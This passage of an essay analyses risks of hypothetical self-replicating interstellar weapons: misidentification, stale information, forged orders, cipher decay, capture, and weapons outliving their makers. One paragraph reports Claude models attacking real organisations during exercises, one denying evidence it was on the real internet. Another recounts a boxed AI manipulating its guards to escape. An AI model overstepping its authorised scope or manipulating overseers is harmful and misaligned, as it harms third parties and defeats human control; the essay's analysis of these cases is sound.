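Statisticians call the share of hostile civilisations the base rate. When it is low, mistaking a small share of the many harmless civilisations for enemies can cause as many attacks as correctly identifying most of the few hostile ones. The table uses illustrative inputs and varies one at a time.

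| Hostile, out of 10,000 | Hostile ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Enemies attacked | Bystanders attacked | Share of attacks that hit enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 99 | 990 | 9% |

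Detecting more of the hostile civilisations does not reduce the number of bystanders attacked. To bring that expected number below one, the test would have to flag fewer than one in 9,900 harmless civilisations. A sender that fears missing even one enemy is likely to loosen the test instead, which moves the result towards the bottom row.

The sender also has to choose the test before it knows how many civilisations are hostile, which it could learn only by exploring the Galaxy. With the same 99% accurate test, between 1% and 92% of attacks hit enemies, depending on that number.

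Attacking harmless civilisations by mistake can leave the sender with more enemies than it started with. Suppose there are ten hostile civilisations and each attack has a 90% chance of success. The machines attack nearly all ten, and about one survives. If they also attack 100 harmless civilisations, about ten of those survive with good reason to hate the sender, which now has about eleven enemies instead of ten.

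The example assumes that the machines have identified the 10,000 civilisations without error. If their search for technology wrongly flagged one in a million systems without it, about 10,000 such systems would join the list. If the test for hostility then flagged 1% of those, the machines would attack about 100 of them. These attacks would kill no one unless a system held life without technology, but they would waste material and might reveal the weapon to distant observers.

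### False alarms in astronomy

Astronomers have detected several natural or accidental signals that looked artificial. In August 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd flicker in the records of a new radio telescope. In late November a faster recorder showed that it consisted of regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, describes how the next measurements made an artificial origin seem more likely. The source was less than about 5,000 km across, and its narrow-band signal swept downwards in frequency, much like a military radar. The geophysicist Edward Bullard told Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, that narrow-band signals would probably mean intelligence.

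Hewish then looked for signs that the transmitter was on a planet, whose motion around its star would make the pulses arrive slightly early or late. He found only the effect of the Earth's own motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found a second source in another part of the sky. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979), Bell Burnell recalled her relief, since two alien civilisations were unlikely to signal the Earth in the same odd way at the same time. The group dropped the idea of aliens in early January, after taking it seriously for about three weeks. The sources were pulsars, spinning neutron stars left by dead stars, and thin gas between the stars had turned their broadband pulses into narrowband ones that swept in frequency.

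The second source reassured Bell because she thought alien signals were very improbable. A weapon whose makers expected many enemies might have classified that source as a second enemy. The pulses had misled the group partly because no earlier telescope was suited to detecting them. A machine exploring new stars would keep finding natural objects that its makers had never catalogued.

A more recent false alarm came from Breakthrough Listen, a programme that searches for alien signals. In 2019 it used the Parkes telescope in Australia to observe Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's software found 4,172,702 narrowband signals. Only 5,160 passed an automatic check that they appeared when the telescope pointed at the star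 and not when it pointed at reference points elsewhere in the sky. After further checks one remained, which the team called BLC1.

BLC1 lasted about five hours and drifted smoothly in frequency, as a transmitter on a moving planet might. Sheikh and colleagues looked for it again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 but did not detect it. They then found dozens of similar signals at frequencies related to those of common electronic clocks. They concluded that several local radio sources had mixed to produce BLC1, and that its fading had matched the telescope's schedule by coincidence. They published this explanation about two and a half years after the signal was recorded.

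Smith and colleagues add that real alien transmitters are clearly rare, so any such signal is probably an unusual case of human interference. The same reasoning would apply to a weapon, because it would carry its own electronic clocks and might pick up transmissions from other machines of its kind.

The third case concerns Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would surround a star to collect its energy and give off waste heat as infrared light. In 2024 a search called Project Hephaistos selected seven candidates from 5 million stars. Dust around young stars and red giants can produce a similar glow, as Ellery notes, but all seven candidates were small, cool stars, which rarely have warm dust.

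The same year, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the candidates, known as A, B and G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) then showed that the source near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Dust hid most of the galaxy's visible light but glowed brightly in the infrared. The infrared telescope could not separate the galaxy from the star, so an ordinary star appeared to have something warm around it.

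The list has since grown by three candidates (H, I and J). *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked every candidate except G against older images.

| Candidates | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| G | Confirmed |
| B and C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| H and J | Marginal |
| D, E, F and I | No obvious sign so far |

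Astronomers plan to observe A with the James Webb Space Telescope. If all seven original candidates turn out to be false, the search will have produced about one false alarm per 700,000 stars. At that rate, a survey of 10 billion systems would produce about 14,000 false alarms, more than the 10,000 real civilisations in the example above.

A machine that flew to candidate G would not make this mistake, because the galaxy would no longer lie almost directly behind the star. Confusing natural objects with technology is therefore most dangerous in a weapon that chooses its targets from far away and hits them without stopping.

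### Old information and changed descendants

A machine that chooses its target from far away also acts on old information. In the earlier example of neighbours 200 light years apart, the delay was 2,200 years, so a machine that reached the Earth in 2026 would be responding to something that happened in about 175 BC. By the time the machine arrived, the guilty party might be extinct, or other people might live on its planet.

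The machine could examine its target again on arrival, but only if it slowed down. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross from Neptune's orbit to the Earth's in less than two days. It could watch the planet through a telescope on the way, but it would have to recognise a change of government or species from a distance. Machines already waiting in every system would avoid the travel delay, but their description of the enemy would still date from the launch.

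The sender's own people would change as well. Most English speakers today cannot read the English of a thousand years ago. Crossing the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. Settlers who left after the weapon might therefore have languages, machines and eventually bodies unfamiliar to it. If the weapon attacked any technology it did not recognise, they would be among its most likely victims, because they would probably live in the same part of the Galaxy.

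Armed forces on Earth use coded signals to tell friends from enemies. The American Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, exchanges such signals with friendly planes, according to MIT Technology Review. The sender of a self-replicating weapon would need a similar system to work at every one of its settlements for as long as the weapon lasted. For example, if the sender had 1,000 settlements and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of failing to answer correctly, the weapon would attack one of them about every ten years.

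### Mistaken targets on Earth

Patriot batteries mistook allied aircraft for enemy targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three airmen. A third allied plane bombed a Patriot radar that had tracked it by mistake. US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It said the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules and fired in what they took to be self-defence, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

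The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot data with other sensors' data. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a passage in which the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

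Almost every aircraft over Iraq was American or British, as Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. That helps explain these losses, because a system that fired at aircraft there was nearly certain to hit a friendly one. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, Fox News reported.

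In the case of the USS Vincennes, people misread information that was largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The crew had taken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave an account that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry contradicted, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed:

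| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Path | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside it |

Before the inquiry's release, a Pentagon official told ABC News that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked well and that human error was mainly responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. A crewman had reported an identification signal used by military aircraft. But Crowe said the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without this report, according to the Los Angeles Times'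 *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The sender would have to choose a similar default for anything its weapon could not identify. A machine that attacks in doubtful cases will destroy many bystanders, because most of what it meets will be unfamiliar, while one that holds its fire will spare any enemy that does not fit the description. The Defense Science Board's remedy was to give the crew a larger role, but the weapon's makers could not play that role from hundreds of light years away.

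An assessment published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 describes software making similar mistakes. In four incidents, its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. It acknowledged signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions, yet separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to be real. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had found a real company but attacked it anyway because its name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic called the models' reasoning biased and their behaviour reckless. It also found that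 each incident involved a single copy of a model, which kept to its assigned task and did not hide its actions.

In both the Vincennes and Mythos 5 cases, the attacker had already settled on an explanation of what was happening and made new evidence fit it. An interstellar weapon could do the same, particularly if its makers had built it to expect enemies. But people investigated these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen. The Vincennes crew also thought they were about to come under attack, and the AI models had orders to break into a target and ran without their usual safeguards. In other respects the weapon's task would be harder. It would have to judge beings that nobody had ever described, whereas the crew and the models were dealing with human aircraft and companies.

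### Could the machine wait and watch?

A machine in no danger could take far longer to decide than the crew of the Vincennes did. It could settle among the outer asteroids, build large telescopes and study a civilisation for centuries before acting. The Cambridge group needed only weeks to rule out aliens, and astronomers explained BLC1 in less than three years. Observing for centuries would remove most confusion between natural objects and technology and update old information. It might also reveal that the inhabitants were related to the machine's makers. Ellery argues that even a civilisation with a policy of striking first would need to explore its surroundings thoroughly to gather military intelligence.

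Whether waiting protects bystanders depends on how the machine uses the time. Suppose it tests a harmless civilisation once a year, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and it attacks after the first alarm. Over a century, it has a 63% chance of attacking. If it instead runs five tests and attacks only when at least three raise an alarm, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. The expected number of bystanders attacked in the earlier example then falls from 99 to 0.1.

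That calculation assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, but a faulty description of the enemy would affect every test. If 0.5% of harmless civilisations fit the description exactly (another illustrative figure), the machines would attack about 50 of them however many times they checked. Watching a civilisation that had never met another would also reveal little about how it would treat one. Its wars at home might suggest that it was dangerous, but by that standard the sender would be dangerous too.

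Waiting also gives the target time to become harder to destroy. The main reason to strike first is to remove a rival before it can spread or strike back. Ellery cites an estimate of a few hundred to a few thousand years between a civilisation's first radio signals and its first interstellar flights. He thinks the gap could be much shorter, because he expects humans to have self-replicating machines about a century after inventing radio, and to have practical interstellar propulsion within the next fifty years.

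If a machine already in place starts watching a civilisation 2,000 years before it can reach another star, the machine can watch for 500 years and still have 1,500 years in which to strike. If the civilisation needs only 150 years to reach that stage, it will have had 350 years of interstellar flight by the time the machine has watched for 500. At a tenth of the speed of light, its ships could have travelled 35 light years, a distance within which there are about 700 stars. Destroying its home planet would no longer destroy the civilisation, and the survivors would know that they had an enemy.

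The sender could order the machine to attack when its target was about to achieve interstellar flight. But the machine would then attack because of what the target could do, and would destroy peaceful explorers along with future conquerors. It could instead wait until the target attacked someone, which would be much better evidence of hostility. That rule might suit a sender that wanted to deter attacks or guard its territory, but the sender would have to give up the first strike.

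## Could another party capture the machines or redirect them?

If a machine watches a civilisation for centuries, the civilisation has that long to study it. Another party could gain the use of the weapon by forging the sender's orders, planting false evidence so that the machines attack somebody else, seizing a machine, or taking over the sender's own command. Any of these might take far fewer resources than building a weapon. Hippke and Learned (2018) make a similar argument in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, saying that aliens who wanted to wipe out humanity would need fewer resources to send a malicious message than a fleet of battleships.

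### Forged orders

To forge an order, an attacker needs a transmitter whose signal the machine can receive, knowledge of the format, and some way to make the order look genuine. An attacker who is closer to the machine than the legitimate sender can use less power. For example, if the sender is 500 light years from the machine and the attacker is one light year away, the attacker needs only 1/250,000 of the sender's power to produce an equally strong signal. The sender could not correct the forgery for 1,000 years, because evidence of it would take 500 years to reach the sender and the correction would take another 500 to reach the machine.

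The machine could ignore any signal that does not come from the direction of home. This check involves no secrets, so it does not weaken with time. But it fails against an attacker who knows where the sender is and can place a transmitter on the line between the sender and the machine. If the machine can tell directions apart to one arcsecond, as good telescopes on Earth can, an attacker transmitting from a light year away has to be within about a third of the Earth-Sun distance of that line, which is not hard for anyone who can travel between stars.

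The sender could also give every machine a password, a long random number that must accompany each order. No advance in mathematics would help an attacker guess it. With 256 random bits, a guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right. But every machine must carry the password, so an attacker who opens one machine can command all the others. Every listener also learns the password the first time the sender transmits it, so it can protect only one order.

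A digital signature avoids both problems by using a pair of keys. The sender signs orders with a private key that the sender keeps, and the machines check them with a public key that cannot produce signatures. An attacker who opens a machine finds only the public key, whereas a stored password could be stolen and used to give orders. But the two keys are mathematically related, so the system is safe only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time, and advances in mathematics could make that possible.

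### How ciphers age

RSA, the best-known signature system, dates from 1977. It relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. Keys of 1024 bits, or a little over 300 digits, were once standard.

On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with less computation (WATTBA, *DeepMind*, 2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two agents took under four days to repeat an experiment in which another group had forged a signature two months earlier. The agents used the equivalent of one processor core running for 391 years, compared with 1,380 years for the earlier group. Antipov credits most of the gain to better code and organisation. Recovering the private key itself would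 still take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

The forgery also required about four billion requests to a device, simulated in software for this test, that would sign whatever the attacker submitted. A sender would be safe from this attack if it kept its signing equipment at home. It would be less safe if its machines used a shared private key to identify themselves to one another, because a captor could send a captured machine as many requests as it liked.

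DeepMind's other result is a method for attacking many keys at once. After a shared preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each further 1024-bit key would take about a thirtieth as much, according to Antipov. An attacker could then break 1,000 keys with roughly 34 times the work of breaking one. Nobody has implemented the method, but it suggests that giving every machine its own key protects a force less than one would expect from the number of keys.

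Neither result threatens newer systems. DeepMind considers keys of 2048 bits or more secure, and the American standards agency NIST had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys. Users on Earth can respond to such results by changing their keys, but a machine at another star keeps the cipher it left with unless the sender replaces it with an order signed under the old cipher. Once an attacker can break the old cipher, the machine cannot distinguish the sender's replacement from the attacker's. If the sender sees a weakness coming 50 years ahead (an illustrative figure), it can protect only the machines within 50 light years, a region with about 2,100 stars at the local density Ellery uses.

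Even 50 years may be optimistic. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits could break a 2048-bit key in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated that doing it in eight hours would take 20 million qubits. No such computer exists yet. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reports two record factorisations on ordinary computers in September 2026, though he still considers 2048-bit keys out of their reach.

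Cryptography designed to resist quantum computers can also fail. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK, a signature scheme of this kind, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a researcher working with its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The model needed about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, Birch reports, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which no deployed system depended on.

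A sender might never learn that its cipher had failed, because whoever breaks a cipher gains by keeping quiet. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the ciphers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks it goes too far to call encryption "cracked". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, and points out that only people with access to classified information can say. If citizens cannot find out whether their own government kept such a secret, a sender is unlikely to find out whether a rival hundreds of light years away has done so.

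The best reply is to use several unrelated ciphers and have the machine obey only orders that pass all of them. Suppose each cipher has a 50% chance of failing in any 1,000 years and the failures are independent. With five ciphers, an attacker has a 3% chance of being able to forge orders after 1,000 years, but a 99.5% chance after 10,000. The failure rate is illustrative, and nobody could supply a real one because the oldest public-key ciphers are about fifty years old. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) asks whether fundamental limits of computation could provide a firmer basis for cryptography than problems that seem hard. If they could, signatures might last as long as the machines, and seizure and betrayal would become the main ways to obtain a working order.

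### Recall against capture

The sender can recall the machines only if they accept orders, but machines that accept orders may also accept a false one from another party. As a compromise, the sender can limit what an order can do.

| Orders the machine accepts | What the sender can do | What a successful forger can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing after launch | Nothing by this route |
| A pause of 100 years | Suspend attacks, if it keeps repeating the order | The same |
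| A permanent stop | End the attacks | Disarm the sender |
| Additions to the list of protected stars | Protect new settlements | Protect itself |
| Any order | Recall or redirect the machines | Turn them on the sender |

As a compromise, the machines could accept only a stop order, which nobody could use to start an attack. But an enemy could forge the order and disarm the party that released the machines, and that party might not find out until it needed the weapon.

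Whether the machines should accept stop orders depends on how likely forgery is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the sender will need to stop a faulty weapon, and that failing to stop it would do 100 points of harm. If the machines accept no orders, the expected harm is 10 points. If a forged stop order would do the sender 20 points of harm, accepting only stop orders is better than accepting none as long as the chance of forgery is below 50%. If the machines accept any order, a forger can turn them on the sender and do 100 points of harm, so the chance of forgery has to be below 10%. These thresholds assume that a genuine order arrives in time to prevent all the harm. If it prevents only half, as is likely when news and orders take centuries to arrive, the thresholds fall to 25% and 5%.

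The compromise suits some senders better than others. A sender that attacks strangers as a precaution may lose little if its weapon stops. But a sender that relies on the weapon to hold off a known enemy could lose everything, in which case a forged stop order would do it as much harm as a forged attack order.

More parties would also have reason to forge a stop order than any other kind. Only a few might want to aim the weapon at someone, but every civilisation within its reach would benefit from switching it off, including those with no quarrel with the sender. Something similar happened to WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files on computers around the world in May 2017. While studying it, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the program tried to contact. The address turned out to be a kill switch, and most copies stopped spreading. Hutchins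 did not need the makers' permission, and did not know beforehand what the address would do.

Potential victims would be safer if the stop order were weakly protected, because they might then be able to send it themselves. A sender that cared more about bystanders than about its own defence might even publish the order, though it would then have little reason to build the weapon.

### False evidence

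An attacker that cannot forge orders might still redirect the machines by faking the signs they use to recognise an enemy. It would need to know or guess those signs and have the means to imitate them. If the rule is "emits narrow radio signals", a hidden transmitter in a silent neighbour's system would be enough. If the rule is "has attacked another civilisation", the attacker would have to stage an attack and make it appear to come from the civilisation it wants the machines to target.

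A weapon built for deterrence is especially vulnerable to a staged attack. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third country would trick two nuclear powers into fighting each other. In the interstellar version, a civilisation that wanted its neighbour destroyed would fire missiles at the sender's planets from the neighbour's direction, and the sender's machines would retaliate against the neighbour. To avoid attacking an innocent civilisation, the machines would have to trace the missiles to their real source, possibly years after the launch.

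Repeated testing helps much less against deception than against accidental recognition errors, because a deceiver that knows the tests can prepare evidence for all of them. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as radio signals, waste heat and ship movements, would make deception harder, and a close inspection would make it harder still. Neither would stop a wealthy attacker that had captured a machine and read its criteria.

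Current AI systems give some reason to expect that another party could manipulate self-replicating weapons. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, compares AI agents to toddlers, capable in many ways but too trusting to be left with strangers, and describes a Google DeepMind paper that sorts attacks on such agents into six kinds. An interstellar weapon might not run on similar software. But a machine that can weigh unfamiliar evidence, as it must to judge intentions well, can be misled in more ways than one that only compares a signal with a threshold.

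Hippke and Learned's paper is relevant to machines that do more than measure. Hippke and Learned consider a message from space that is too long or complex to read on paper, so people need a computer to analyse it. The message may contain harmful code. If the sender has compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it are code, and even a common system for typesetting equations is a full programming language.

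The usual proposal is to study the message on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an artificial intelligence, which a small group runs in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled bombs ready to destroy it. They argue that this could still fail, because the group has to talk to the AI to learn anything from it. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or bargain with a guard whose daughter is dying. They conclude that if it has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape. They infer that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, and that a recipient unwilling to take any risk has to destroy the message. Hippke and Learned favour reading it, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large.

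Their step from "some chance in every period" to "eventually" holds only if the chance does not shrink quickly over time. The chance probably would not shrink for a machine that waits at a star, because the inhabitants would learn more about the machine as it learned about them. If, again for illustration, they had a one in 100,000 chance each year of taking it over by talking to it, their total chance would be about 1% over 1,000 years but more than 99.99% over a million.

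The argument applies to a weapon only to the extent that it processes the content of incoming signals. A receiver that measures a signal's width and discards the contents runs no outside code. One that accepts only messages of a single fixed length, and compares each with a stored pattern, gives an attacker few ways to exploit it. A weapon that learned its target's language to find out whether the target was hostile would be in the same position as Hippke and Learned's guard, with nobody to consult. A sender can therefore protect its weapon by making it unable to converse, but then the weapon can't find out that a suspected enemy wants peace.

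### Seizing a machine

Someone who captures an ordinary weapon gets one weapon and some clues about how to make more. In 1944 the Soviet Union acquired three intact American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings on its territory. Soviet engineers copied them almost part by part, but the first copy did not fly until 1947 because Soviet industry had to learn to make the materials and components.

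A universal constructor would let a captor skip that stage, because one intact machine holds both the factory and a complete description of the factory. A captor that could run it would only have to supply an asteroid. If copying took three years and every machine built two copies per round, one captured machine would become 531,441 after 36 years. (The copying time is illustrative.)

*Self-replicating machines and risk*, an essay from the nanotechnology organisation Foresight, argues that self-replication is a poor measure of this danger. It compares two imagined desktop factories. The first makes tiny blocks from raw chemicals and assembles them into products, while the second only assembles ready-made blocks. The second would be much easier to design as a self-replicator, but a hostile government would gain more from the first, which can build the second and cannot be built by it. The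 danger depends on how much of the production chain a captor gets.

An interstellar weapon would give a captor the most, because it has to contain everything needed to turn rock into a finished machine. Borgue and Hein's partially self-replicating probe would give a captor less, because it carries its microchips from home instead of making them. But a civilisation able to catch an interstellar probe could probably make the chips itself.

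The safeguards against copying errors are almost useless against a captor, who can edit the instructions and calculate a new checksum to match. The captor could also add rings to the tail that limits copying and rewrite the description of the enemy. Error-correcting codes would then preserve the captor's version as accurately as they had preserved the sender's.

A captured machine would also help its captor with the other kinds of attack. It contains any shared password and the exact criteria for recognising an enemy. Its list of protected stars is a map of the sender's settlements. Encrypting this information would give only limited protection, since the machine needs the key to read its own instructions.

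The main defence is to make the machine destroy itself when someone tampers with it. Self-replication makes this unusually affordable, because the other machines replace those lost to false alarms. If 10% of machines destroyed themselves needlessly in each generation, the force would need only about 27 rounds of copying instead of 24 to reach 282 billion. But a captor has to succeed only once. If self-destruction worked 99% of the time and successive attempts were independent, a rival that caught 300 machines would have a 95% chance of getting at least one intact. (Both failure rates are illustrative.)

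### Stolen and escaped weapons on Earth

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, are the closest thing to self-replicating weapons that anyone has used. The worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its makers limited each infected USB drive to infecting three computers and set the worm to stop spreading on a fixed date in June 2012.

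Stuxnet escaped from its target anyway. A security firm in Belarus identified it in June 2010, and by late September the American company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. It did little physical damage elsewhere, because it sabotaged only equipment that matched a specific description. That is encouraging for a sender, because the targeting still worked after the worm had spread beyond its target. But every infected computer held a copy that strangers could study. Security companies around the world published analyses of it, and within weeks of its discovery other malicious programs were exploiting one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used.

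The sender of an interstellar weapon faces a more troubling precedent in a tool that the NSA built to break into computers running Windows. The NSA had kept the underlying flaw secret for its own use. After someone stole the tool, Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Two attacks soon made use of it:

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
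|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Blamed by the US and British governments on | North Korea | The Russian military |
| Main target | None in particular | Ukraine |
| Consequences | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; English hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments | Severe disruption at companies including the shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck; about 10 billion dollars in damage, by a White House estimate |

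Within three months of its publication, an American tool had helped two of America's adversaries harm US companies and allies. NotPetya also spread to firms in Russia, its makers' country, including the oil company Rosneft.

Stolen software spreads this fast because copying it costs almost nothing. Physical weapons have usually been harder to copy, since a thief who steals the plans for a missile still needs a missile industry to build it. A universal constructor would remove that protection. Self-replicating weapons would also be harder to defend against than stolen software. Microsoft's patch protected computers from the stolen tool, and many WannaCry victims had not installed it, but no patch could protect a planet from a self-replicating weapon.

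### A faction at home

A faction within the sender's own civilisation could redirect the machines without forgery or deception if it controlled the private key and a transmitter, because its orders would pass every test of authenticity the machines can apply. A machine 500 light years away cannot determine whether an order came from a lawful government or from the officers who had just overthrown it. Its makers may also not have agreed on what it should do if their civilisation split.

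Builders could also insert hidden instructions before launch. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a program that builds other programs could add a secret weakness to them and to later versions of itself without leaving a trace in the text that programmers read. Von Neumann's copier would copy such an addition without checking it. The sender's best defence is to have rival teams inspect the instructions and build test machines independently, because the instructions can't be inspected after launch.

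The sender can guard against misuse of the keys by dividing control among several holders. In the table, each holder has a 10% chance per century of losing control of a key to a rival faction and, separately, a 5% chance of losing the key altogether. These rates are illustrative, and the holders' failures are assumed to be independent.

| Keys needed for an order | Faction can give orders after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Sender cannot give orders after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
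|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 77% | 0.1% | 32% |
| All 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 12% | 23% | 92% |

Requiring three of five keys to command the machines works very well for a century. After a thousand years it is worse than a single key at keeping a faction out, because by then a faction has probably obtained at least three of the keys. Requiring all five keeps factions out for longer, but the sender will almost certainly lose the ability to recall its machines.

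On Earth, organisations avoid this decline by replacing keys whenever a holder leaves or comes under suspicion. The sender could do the same for machines a few light years away. But a machine 500 light years away would keep accepting the old keys for 500 years after the sender cancelled them, and a faction with a transmitter closer to the machine could use them throughout that time.

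## What happens if the weapon outlasts its makers or their war?

Recall orders and divided keys are useful only while someone at home still holds the keys and wants to control the weapon. A self-replicating weapon could keep operating long after that, because copying lets it outlive any single machine.

### Why the line outlives its machines

A lone machine with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. Copying renews the hardware, since each offspring starts with new parts. The line can continue as long as machines leave, on average, more than one working copy each before they fail. If 80% of machines build two working copies and the other 20% break down before building any, a line that starts with one machine has a 25% chance of dying out. A line that starts with ten has about one chance in a million. (All these rates are illustrative.)

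A line of weapons that each build their own replacement would not soon run out of material. Replacing a 1,000-ton machine every century for a million years takes 10 million tons, roughly the mass of one rocky asteroid 200 metres across, and the machines could also melt down their predecessors and reuse the material. The line could end sooner if each generation built the next less accurately, as in Kowald's model, but a sender that wanted reliable weapons would have designed against this.

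Suppose, for illustration, that the war lasts 1,000 years and the machines and their descendants last a million. Then 99.9% of the weapon's operating life comes after its purpose has ended. At a tenth of the speed of light, the machines could reach stars up to 100 light years away during the war, or about 17,000 of the 17 million stars within 1,000 light years. They would reach the other 99.9% only after the war was over.

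### Who could call the machines off?

The weapon's purpose can end in four ways. In two, the sender's government still has the right to stop the machines, and in the other two that right is disputed or belongs to nobody.

| How the purpose ends | Who has the authority to stop the machines | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | The sender's government | The order arrives late |
| The enemy dies out | The sender's government | Nobody can be sure it has happened |
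| The sender dies out | Nobody | Nobody holds the keys |
| The sender's descendants reject the order | Open to dispute | The machines cannot tell them from usurpers |

A machine 500 light years away would fight on for at least 500 years after a peace treaty, because no order to stop could reach it sooner. Governments have already agreed rules for weapons left behind after a war. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the landmine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires the parties to clear or safely maintain minefields "without delay" once active hostilities end. Whoever controls the ground is responsible, and a party that laid mines on ground it has since lost must provide technical and material help. The parties must also keep records of where the mines are, how many there are and how long they last. The sender of a self-replicating weapon could supply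 such records only for the machines it built itself. It could help its former enemy by handing over the stop order, if the weapon accepts one.

Even if an order to stop reaches the weapon, the weapon must accept it as genuine. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered. He thought leaflets announcing the surrender were enemy tricks, and gave up only when his former commanding officer flew in and relieved him of duty. By then, the army that had given Onoda his orders no longer existed. A machine designed to reject forged orders would also reject news of peace unless the news came with a valid signature.

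If the enemy dies out, the sender may never know, because an empty system looks the same as one where the enemy is hiding well. For example, if there is a 10% chance that enemies are hiding at a star, and a century of searching would find them 20% of the time, ten centuries of finding nothing reduce the chance to about 1%. The chance never reaches zero, so the sender has to decide before launch how low it must fall before the machines stop. Meanwhile, the machines keep applying their test, and once the last enemy is gone, every attack hits a bystander. In the earlier example of 10,000 civilisations, a test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 100 of them.

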